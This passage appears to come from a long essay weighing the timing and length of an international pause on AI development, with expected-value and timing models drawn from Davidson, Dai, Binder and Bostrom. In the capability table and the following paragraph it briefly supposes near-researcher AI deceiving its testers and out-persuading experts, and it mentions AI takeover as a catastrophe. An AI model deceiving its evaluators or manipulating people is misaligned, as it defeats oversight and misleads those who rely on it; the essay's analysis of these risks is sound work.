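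Davidson replied in the thread that he thinks a pause would help much more, plausibly ten times as much, if it began when AI was good enough to work on these problems itself. He would therefore choose an international pause starting in two years over one starting now, though he calls his views very tentative and supports efforts to make a pause more likely. He doubts that a pause just after the release of GPT-4 would have achieved anything useful.

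If a later pause really would be ten times as useful, waiting makes sense unless it cuts the chance of getting a pause to less than a tenth of what it is now. This calculation leaves out the danger during the two-year wait. A 5% chance that AI kills everyone in that time could easily outweigh the benefit of better philosophy afterwards.

Dai replied that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would set a precedent and put inspectors in place for a later one. If the early pause lasted until AI was good at philosophy and strategy, he said, later pauses would be much easier. Davidson had been assuming that the world could manage only a few pauses. He agreed that an early pause might make a later one more likely, but thought it could also make one less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. He also suggested that slowing development might be better than stopping it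 for the same total delay, because researchers could then deal with problems as they arose.

Davidson's other reply was that AI has been fairly good at philosophy and strategy so far. The experiments partly support both sides. AI can already out-persuade world-champion debaters, while judging the quality of arguments remains its weakest skill in *ArgBench*, which is roughly the imbalance Dai fears. Newer models do judge philosophical arguments better than older ones, but nobody seems to have measured whether this skill is improving faster or slower than persuasion, and that matters more than anything else in the disagreement. Waiting for better AI would help people reflect if judgement is catching up, but if it is falling behind, AI becomes a more dangerous adviser with every year of progress.

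### Where development could stop

A pause could leave the world with anything from the models of a few years ago to AI almost as good as a human researcher.

| Most capable AI available | Help with reflection | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Models of about 2023 | Summarising opinions, drafting statements that a group can accept | Little help with new arguments; frequent errors |
| Today's models | Also checking facts, giving advice, finding objections and judging some arguments | Out-persuading experts; false claims that people don't notice; making opinions more alike |
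| AI close to a human researcher | Also doing much of the research in philosophy and strategy | Deceiving its testers; helping someone build advanced AI; expertise in persuasion without equal judgement |

The models of 2023 were more useful than Davidson implies, since the Habermas Machine experiments took place that spring. But going back to them would be difficult, because nobody can withdraw the newer models that are already public.

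If a pause began today, people would still have a great deal of AI help with moral reflection, but also AI that can be more persuasive than experts. A pause would keep this danger from growing but would not remove it. Governments would still need rules for AI advisers, and the rating agency that MacAskill proposes would be at least as useful during a pause as without one.

Today's models might also improve a little during a pause. The MIRI draft permits small amounts of further training on existing models. Researchers built the Habermas Machine by training an existing language model on people's opinions and votes, and they could try the same with judgements of arguments. *ArgBench* reports that models trained on some argument tasks often struggle to transfer the skill to others, though results were promising for some tests of quality and reasoning. Anyone who wants the pause to improve reflection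 should make sure the rules allow this research.

AI close to a human researcher in ability would help moral reflection the most, but it would also be the most dangerous. It would be only slightly less capable than advanced AI, and a secret project could use it to develop advanced AI. Testers might also be unable to tell whether it was trustworthy or deceptive, in which case people would be foolish to let it guide their values.

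The chance that a pause might become permanent strengthens Davidson's argument for waiting in one way, because it would be better to have good AI philosophers before the pause than never to have them. But a pause that began once AI was that capable would probably be less likely to last, because advanced AI would be so much easier to build. Stopping earlier makes permanent relinquishment more likely but uncontrolled superintelligence less likely. I expect most people who fear extinction would accept that tradeoff, since people who stop too early can still change their minds.

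### Reflection with narrow tools

People can reflect without advanced AI, though it may take them a long time. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for deciding who gets a donated kidney. The old rules gave weight to how many more years a patient could expect to live, which critics worried was unfair to older people. Doctors, patients and campaigners argued through several rounds of consultation and took 20 years to agree on a ten-factor formula, which both doctors and patient groups praised. At that pace, a thirty-year pause would be long enough to settle one moral question of similar size, though people could work on many at once.

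Ord's narrow tools could help with some parts of moral reflection. Wikipedia gathers facts. A theorem prover can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or whether a set of moral principles contradicts itself, but it can't show whether the premises are true, and most disagreements in ethics are about premises. Pol.is, an online system where people vote on one another's statements, groups users by how they vote and shows where the groups agree. It can handle huge numbers of people, but it relies on short statements and votes, so it may miss the reasons behind them.

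Better institutions would help too, and some need no new technology. MacAskill notes that researchers have known for decades about voting methods far better than the usual one, in which each voter picks one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins. They also know that randomly chosen citizens can deliberate well if they have time and good information. Hardly any major institution has made much use of these findings, mainly because new rules would take power from people who benefit from the old ones. Advanced AI could propose still better methods, but its proposals would face the same resistance unless it also had the power to impose them.

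Narrow AI tools are good at facts, logic and counting opinions, but they offer little help in thinking of new moral ideas. People have come up with such ideas by themselves before, as the campaign against the slave trade shows. Whether they need help now depends on how hard the remaining questions are. Working out that slavery is wrong may be much easier than working out how many digital minds to create, or how to compare their happiness with ours.

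### Reflection by cleverer people

If the remaining questions are too hard for people as they are, the human enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares favour might help. Enhanced people would grow up among everyone else, so others could get to know and argue with them over many years. An AI might persuade a million people in an afternoon, whereas a brilliant human philosopher has to publish books and wait for critics to reply.

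Enhancement is slow, however, if it starts with embryos. If the first enhanced children were born ten years into a pause and began serious research at 25, they would start work in year 35, after a thirty-year pause had ended. A second generation, whom the first might help to enhance further, would start at least 25 years later. Methods that worked on adults would be much faster, but nobody has one that makes people dramatically more intelligent.

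Governments might not allow heritable embryo editing either. The United States bans trials of it, and a society cautious enough to stop AI for a generation might be just as cautious about changing its children. Parents can choose between embryos without editing them, but that would probably raise intelligence only slightly.

Intelligence is also different from wisdom. Wei Dai thinks some human flaws would be hard to fix even with enhancement, and clever people can be good at defending what they already want to believe. Enhanced people might also find it easier to build advanced AI in secret. Still, people could watch the first enhanced generation for decades before relying on its judgement, and they would have far more experience judging human character than judging machines.

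## How the risk of permanence changes the best length of a pause

A longer pause gives people more time to make AI safe and to think about what they want from it, but it is also more likely to become permanent. Simple arithmetic helps weigh that benefit against that risk, although most of the numbers below are illustrations rather than estimates.

### The break-even chance of hardening

Let *A* be the value of going ahead now, *B* the value of a pause that ends, and *S* the value of permanent relinquishment. If the pause has a chance *q* of hardening, it is worth (1 − *q*)*B* + *qS* on average. This is more than *A* whenever *q* is below

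*q*∗ = (*B* − *A*)/(*B* − *S*).

The numerator is what we gain from a temporary pause compared with going ahead now, and the denominator is what we lose if the pause becomes permanent instead of ending.

Suppose that advanced AI built today has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and that a pause would cut this to 10%. Suppose also that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the pause, that a future with advanced AI is worth 0.5 on the flourishing scale, and that a permanently halted world is worth 0.005. If we multiply survival by flourishing, as MacAskill does, the value of building now (*A*) is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the value of building after a pause (*B*) is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.4455. The break-even chance of the pause becoming permanent is then 0.0455/0.4405, or about 10%.

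| Change to the example | Break-even chance of hardening |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Reflection during the pause raises flourishing to 0.6 | 25% |
| Worse values after the pause lower flourishing to 0.45 | 0.2% |
| AI risk falls from 50% to 10% | 44% |
| AI risk falls from 5% to 2.5% | 2% |
| The halted world is worth 0.35 | 48% |

A pause's effect on people's values can matter as much as its effect on safety. If reflection during the pause makes the future a fifth better, the pause is worth taking even with a one-in-four chance that it never ends. If people instead come out of it with slightly worse values, nearly all the benefit of safer AI disappears.

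People who expect AI to be very dangerous should tolerate a much higher chance that a pause becomes permanent than people who don't. Two people who agree that a treaty has a 5% chance of becoming permanent could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to sign it. Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% can't settle that disagreement, because it includes pauses that would eventually end.

The break-even chance of the pause becoming permanent is about 10% whether the halted world is worth 0.005 or 10^-16, so the enormous numbers in Bostrom's estimates of humanity's potential make almost no difference to it. Someone can therefore believe that permanent relinquishment is as bad as extinction and still accept a small chance of it, just as supporters of building AI accept a small chance of extinction. If the halted world is worth at least 0.40, the value of going ahead now, no chance of the pause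 becoming permanent is too high.

Under the survival standard, nothing is lost if a pause becomes permanent, as long as the halted world stays safe. Going ahead now scores 0.80, a pause that ends scores about 0.89, and a permanent halt scores about 0.99 because it avoids the risk from AI. The permanent halt therefore ranks first instead of last. But if the halted world faces a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, it will almost certainly die out eventually, and its long-run score is close to zero. Pausing and going ahead then score the same when the chance of permanence is about 10%, so the break-even point is again about 10%, even under the survival standard.

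The example also counts an AI catastrophe as worth nothing. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* objects that AIs that took over might build an advanced civilisation full of morally valuable beings. If such a future were worth 0.25, the break-even chance would fall to about 4%, and if it were worth more than about 0.45, the pause would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to end. A reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper worried instead that AI might leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. If the average AI catastrophe were worth −0.5, the break-even chance would rise to about 25%.

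### Binder's timing rule

The break-even formula applies to the pause as a whole, but governments also have to decide how long it should last. In Binder's (2021) simple model, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote, waiting makes superintelligence safer but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers. The best time to stop waiting is when the proportional gain in safety equals the yearly background risk.

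To see why, let *p* be the chance that superintelligence built at a given time causes extinction, and let *d* be the yearly background risk. Success requires humanity to survive until that time and then survive the launch, which has a chance of 1 − *p*. If *p* falls at a rate *g*, another year of waiting adds about *gp* to the chance of surviving the launch, a proportional gain of *gp*/(1 − *p*). It also costs a fraction *d* of the chance of getting that far. Waiting helps as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and the two are equal when

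*p* = *d*/(*d* + *g*).

Suppose that AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, which makes *g* about 0.051, and that the background risk is 0.1% a year, close to what Ord's estimates imply for dangers other than AI. The best time to launch is then after about 46 years, when AI risk has fallen to 1.9%. Waiting until then raises humanity's chance of success from 80% to 94%.

This wait depends heavily on the background risk. It would be about 90 years at a risk of 0.01% a year, and four years at 1%. A government that believed it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war might want to launch after four years, even though humanity would do better to wait 46. Waiting forever is never best in this model, because a constant background risk would eventually kill everyone, and even a poor chance of success is better than none.

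### Adding a yearly chance of hardening

We can include hardening in the rule by treating it as another background danger. If there is a 1% chance each year that the pause becomes impossible to lift, and we count this as a total loss, the yearly risk from waiting rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. It is then best to launch when AI risk has fallen only to 17.7%, which takes about two years instead of 46.

The table gives the best wait in years for other assumptions, all with a background risk of 0.1%.

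| AI risk at the start, and its yearly fall | No hardening | 0.1% a year | 0.5% a year | 1% a year | 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 5% | 46 | 33 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 50%, falling by 5% | 64 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 11 |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 29 | 23 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| 20%, falling by 1% | 79 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5%, falling by 5% | 19 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 1% yearly chance of hardening is fairly pessimistic, since it adds up to 37% over 46 years. The 0.1% column, where the best wait is 33 years, fits someone who thinks a 46-year pause has about a 5% chance of becoming permanent. The danger of hardening is a strong reason to shorten a pause when safety research is slow, and a weaker one when the initial risk is very high or research is fast.

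The two-year result is also less precise than it looks. With a 1% yearly chance of hardening, humanity's chance of success is 80.0% if it goes ahead at once, 80.2% after the best wait, 80.0% after five years, 78.9% after ten and 59% after 46. On these assumptions, we have good reason to avoid a half-century pause, but almost no reason to prefer going ahead at once to waiting five years.

Counting a pause that becomes permanent as a total loss makes sense if the world it leaves is worth 1% of a future with safe AI. If that world is worth half as much as a future with safe AI, the best length for a pause rises from two years to 14.

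The chance of hardening may also grow as a pause gets older, because people get used to the pause and the AI industry loses influence. If the chance begins at zero and rises by 0.02 percentage points a year, reaching 1% after fifty years, the best wait is about 18 years. In that case, the early years of a pause carry relatively little risk, and a review after ten or fifteen years is much more valuable than one after fifty.

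### Why Bostrom's waits are so short

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes a similar calculation for people now alive. In his basic model, a person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before superintelligence and a far smaller one afterwards. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens.

If the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and this risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20% but falls by only 5% a year, his formula gives no wait at all, while Binder's rule gives 46 years. Almost all of that difference comes from what is lost by waiting, because the average person is far more likely to die in the next year than humanity is to go extinct.

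In this model, an early launch is more attractive when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. Very fast progress soon makes AI safe enough, while very slow progress makes waiting almost pointless. The best wait is longest when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful.

Other assumptions change the best launch date, usually by a few years at most. In the case with an eight-month wait, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before extends the wait to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If people also value each additional year less the longer they live, the best wait is 1.1 years.

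Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases and sums up his approach to them as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until advanced AI becomes possible, researchers can work only with weaker systems, but after that they can study the system they intend to launch. He expects this to bring weeks or months of rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown. The best pause after advanced AI becomes possible is often a few months or a small number of years. In some cases it is even best to reach that point faster than the world otherwise would, because the later research is so much more productive.

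He also considers tests that give imperfect evidence about how safe a system is. With such tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. This supports a pause with an exit condition, provided somebody is willing and able to act when the condition is met.

Better medicine would be a reason to wait longer. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a launch in 50 years might make sense, since most people now alive could expect to see it. A paused world that cured the diseases of old age with narrow AI could therefore reasonably wait much longer. One reader complained that Bostrom says how such a breakthrough would affect the launch date but never estimates how likely it is.

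### Critics of Bostrom's models

In the preamble to the version he posted online, Bostrom says he originally meant to include the impersonal perspective, which also counts future generations, but left it for later work that "might never get done". We therefore can't use his models to judge whether a ten-year or a fifty-year pause is better for humanity's long-term future.

Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom make bold claims in favour of speed and then, when someone objects, retreat to saying he has only worked out the implications of one moral view. He adds that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. He expects the average person would be incredulous if asked to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Nobody seems to have surveyed people on this, but he is probably right that few people think about their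 lives the way these models assume.

Häggström also points out that in some of Bostrom's cases it is best to launch immediately despite a 95% risk. In the basic model, this happens only if safety research makes no progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 15.5 years.

His objection about consent is harder to answer. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention this. Replying to a similar complaint from Jan Kulveit, Bostrom wrote that the patient decides whether to have risky surgery, but others can still work out the trade-offs to inform that choice. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who should act on it. The demand for consent also applies to a permanent ban, which would take a possible cure away from people who are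 already dying.

Other readers objected that the approach would also justify unreasonable conclusions. One argued that any previous generation, reasoning the same way, would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. In the same discussion, Bostrom defended the paper by saying that it can be useful to work out what follows from different theoretical positions. In his reply to Kulveit, he said that he would not endorse this position all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view.

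Another reader tested how much Bostrom's results depend on leaving out future generations. The reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for their descendants, and calculated the latest they could then launch. In the eight-month case, the wait grew to 11 years. People could still expect to live 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table grew by at least four years. If people would give up half, every wait was at least 28 years. The method is crude because it finds the latest launch people would accept rather than the best one, but it shows that even a modest concern for the future can lengthen a pause from months to a decade or more.

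The same reader found a mistake in Bostrom's table. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31.4 years, not the 14.3 he gives.

A third reader suspected that a society using these models would never launch. If the best wait is three years today, people who repeat the calculation next year will get three years again, and the pause will harden into a permanent one. But AI will be safer by next year, so the calculation should then give two years. The wait would stay at three years only if safety research stalled or the people judging it refused to believe it had succeeded.

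### Whether each extra year is worth more or less than the last

In the examples so far, each year of pause usually adds less safety than the year before. Cutting the risk by a twentieth removes one percentage point when the risk is 20%, but only a tenth of a point when it is 2%. This pattern is reasonable if researchers solve the easiest problems first.

The later years could instead be the most valuable. Suppose a good future depends on solving eight independent problems. Each has an even chance of already being solved, and every decade of pause halves the chance that it is still unsolved. The chance that all eight are solved is 0.4% at the start, 10% after ten years, 34% after twenty and 60% after thirty. The second and third decades each add more than twice as much as the first, because solving seven problems is no use while the eighth remains.

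Enhanced researchers could have a similar effect if they started work only after several decades. A pause might also do little good until enough people understood the danger to make sensible decisions about AI, and much more good after that.

If most of the benefit of a pause comes late, a medium-length pause may be the worst choice. Suppose AI risk stays at 20% for thirty years and then falls to 2% over the next ten, and each year carries a 0.1% chance that the pause becomes permanent and a 0.1% chance of some other catastrophe. Humanity's chance of success is 80% if it goes ahead now, 77% if it waits twenty years and 90% if it waits forty, so it should either wait the full forty years or not wait at all. Binder's rule doesn't account for this because it compares only one year with the next, and the first year of this pause brings no benefit.

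But long pauses of this kind are also the most likely to become permanent. If the chance of that is 1% each year, waiting forty years in the same example gives only a 63% chance of success. People who support a long pause because its benefits come late therefore need to be especially confident that they can end it.

### If a hardened pause can still end

The examples also assume that a hardened pause never ends, but a change of government or public opinion could end any ban. Suppose that each year after a pause appears to have hardened, there is a 1% chance that people lift it and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If AI is safe by the time they lift it, the supposedly permanent ban takes away only about 9% of humanity's chance of success.

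In the earlier example with a 1% yearly chance of hardening, this raises the best planned pause from two years to about 37. If the chance of lifting a hardened pause is only 0.05% a year, the best planned pause is about nine years. So an amendment procedure that people can realistically use may do more to justify a long pause than slightly faster safety research.

This applies mainly to people who care about the distant future. For someone who is 70 today, a century-long ban is effectively permanent.

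### Pausing now or near the end

A pause of a given length may achieve much more if it comes late. Suppose that, before advanced AI is possible, safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year, and that a pause has a 1% chance each year of becoming permanent. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% then takes about 13.5 years, and the pause has a 12.6% chance of becoming permanent in that time. This is above the break-even chance of 10%, so the pause does more harm than good by the flourishing standard. If researchers could halve the risk in a single year by studying the finished system, a late pause would have only a 1% chance of becoming permanent and would easily be worthwhile.

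But the late pause may never happen, because a rival might be only weeks behind or the system might already be too dangerous to study. If the yearly chance of hardening is 0.2%, the early pause gives humanity an 86% chance of success, compared with about 90% for a late pause and 80% for no pause. Relying on the late pause is better only if it has at least a two-in-three chance of happening. The early pause could also make a late one possible by creating treaties and inspectors, an advantage this comparison leaves out.

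The world may also be more dangerous once AI is close to its final form. Bostrom mentions new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones and war between great powers. If the yearly background risk rose to 2% during a late pause, each year of waiting would add twenty times as much risk as in the earlier examples, so the best pause would be short. Each year of an early pause would be safer, but researchers would have less to study because the near-final AI systems wouldn't exist yet.
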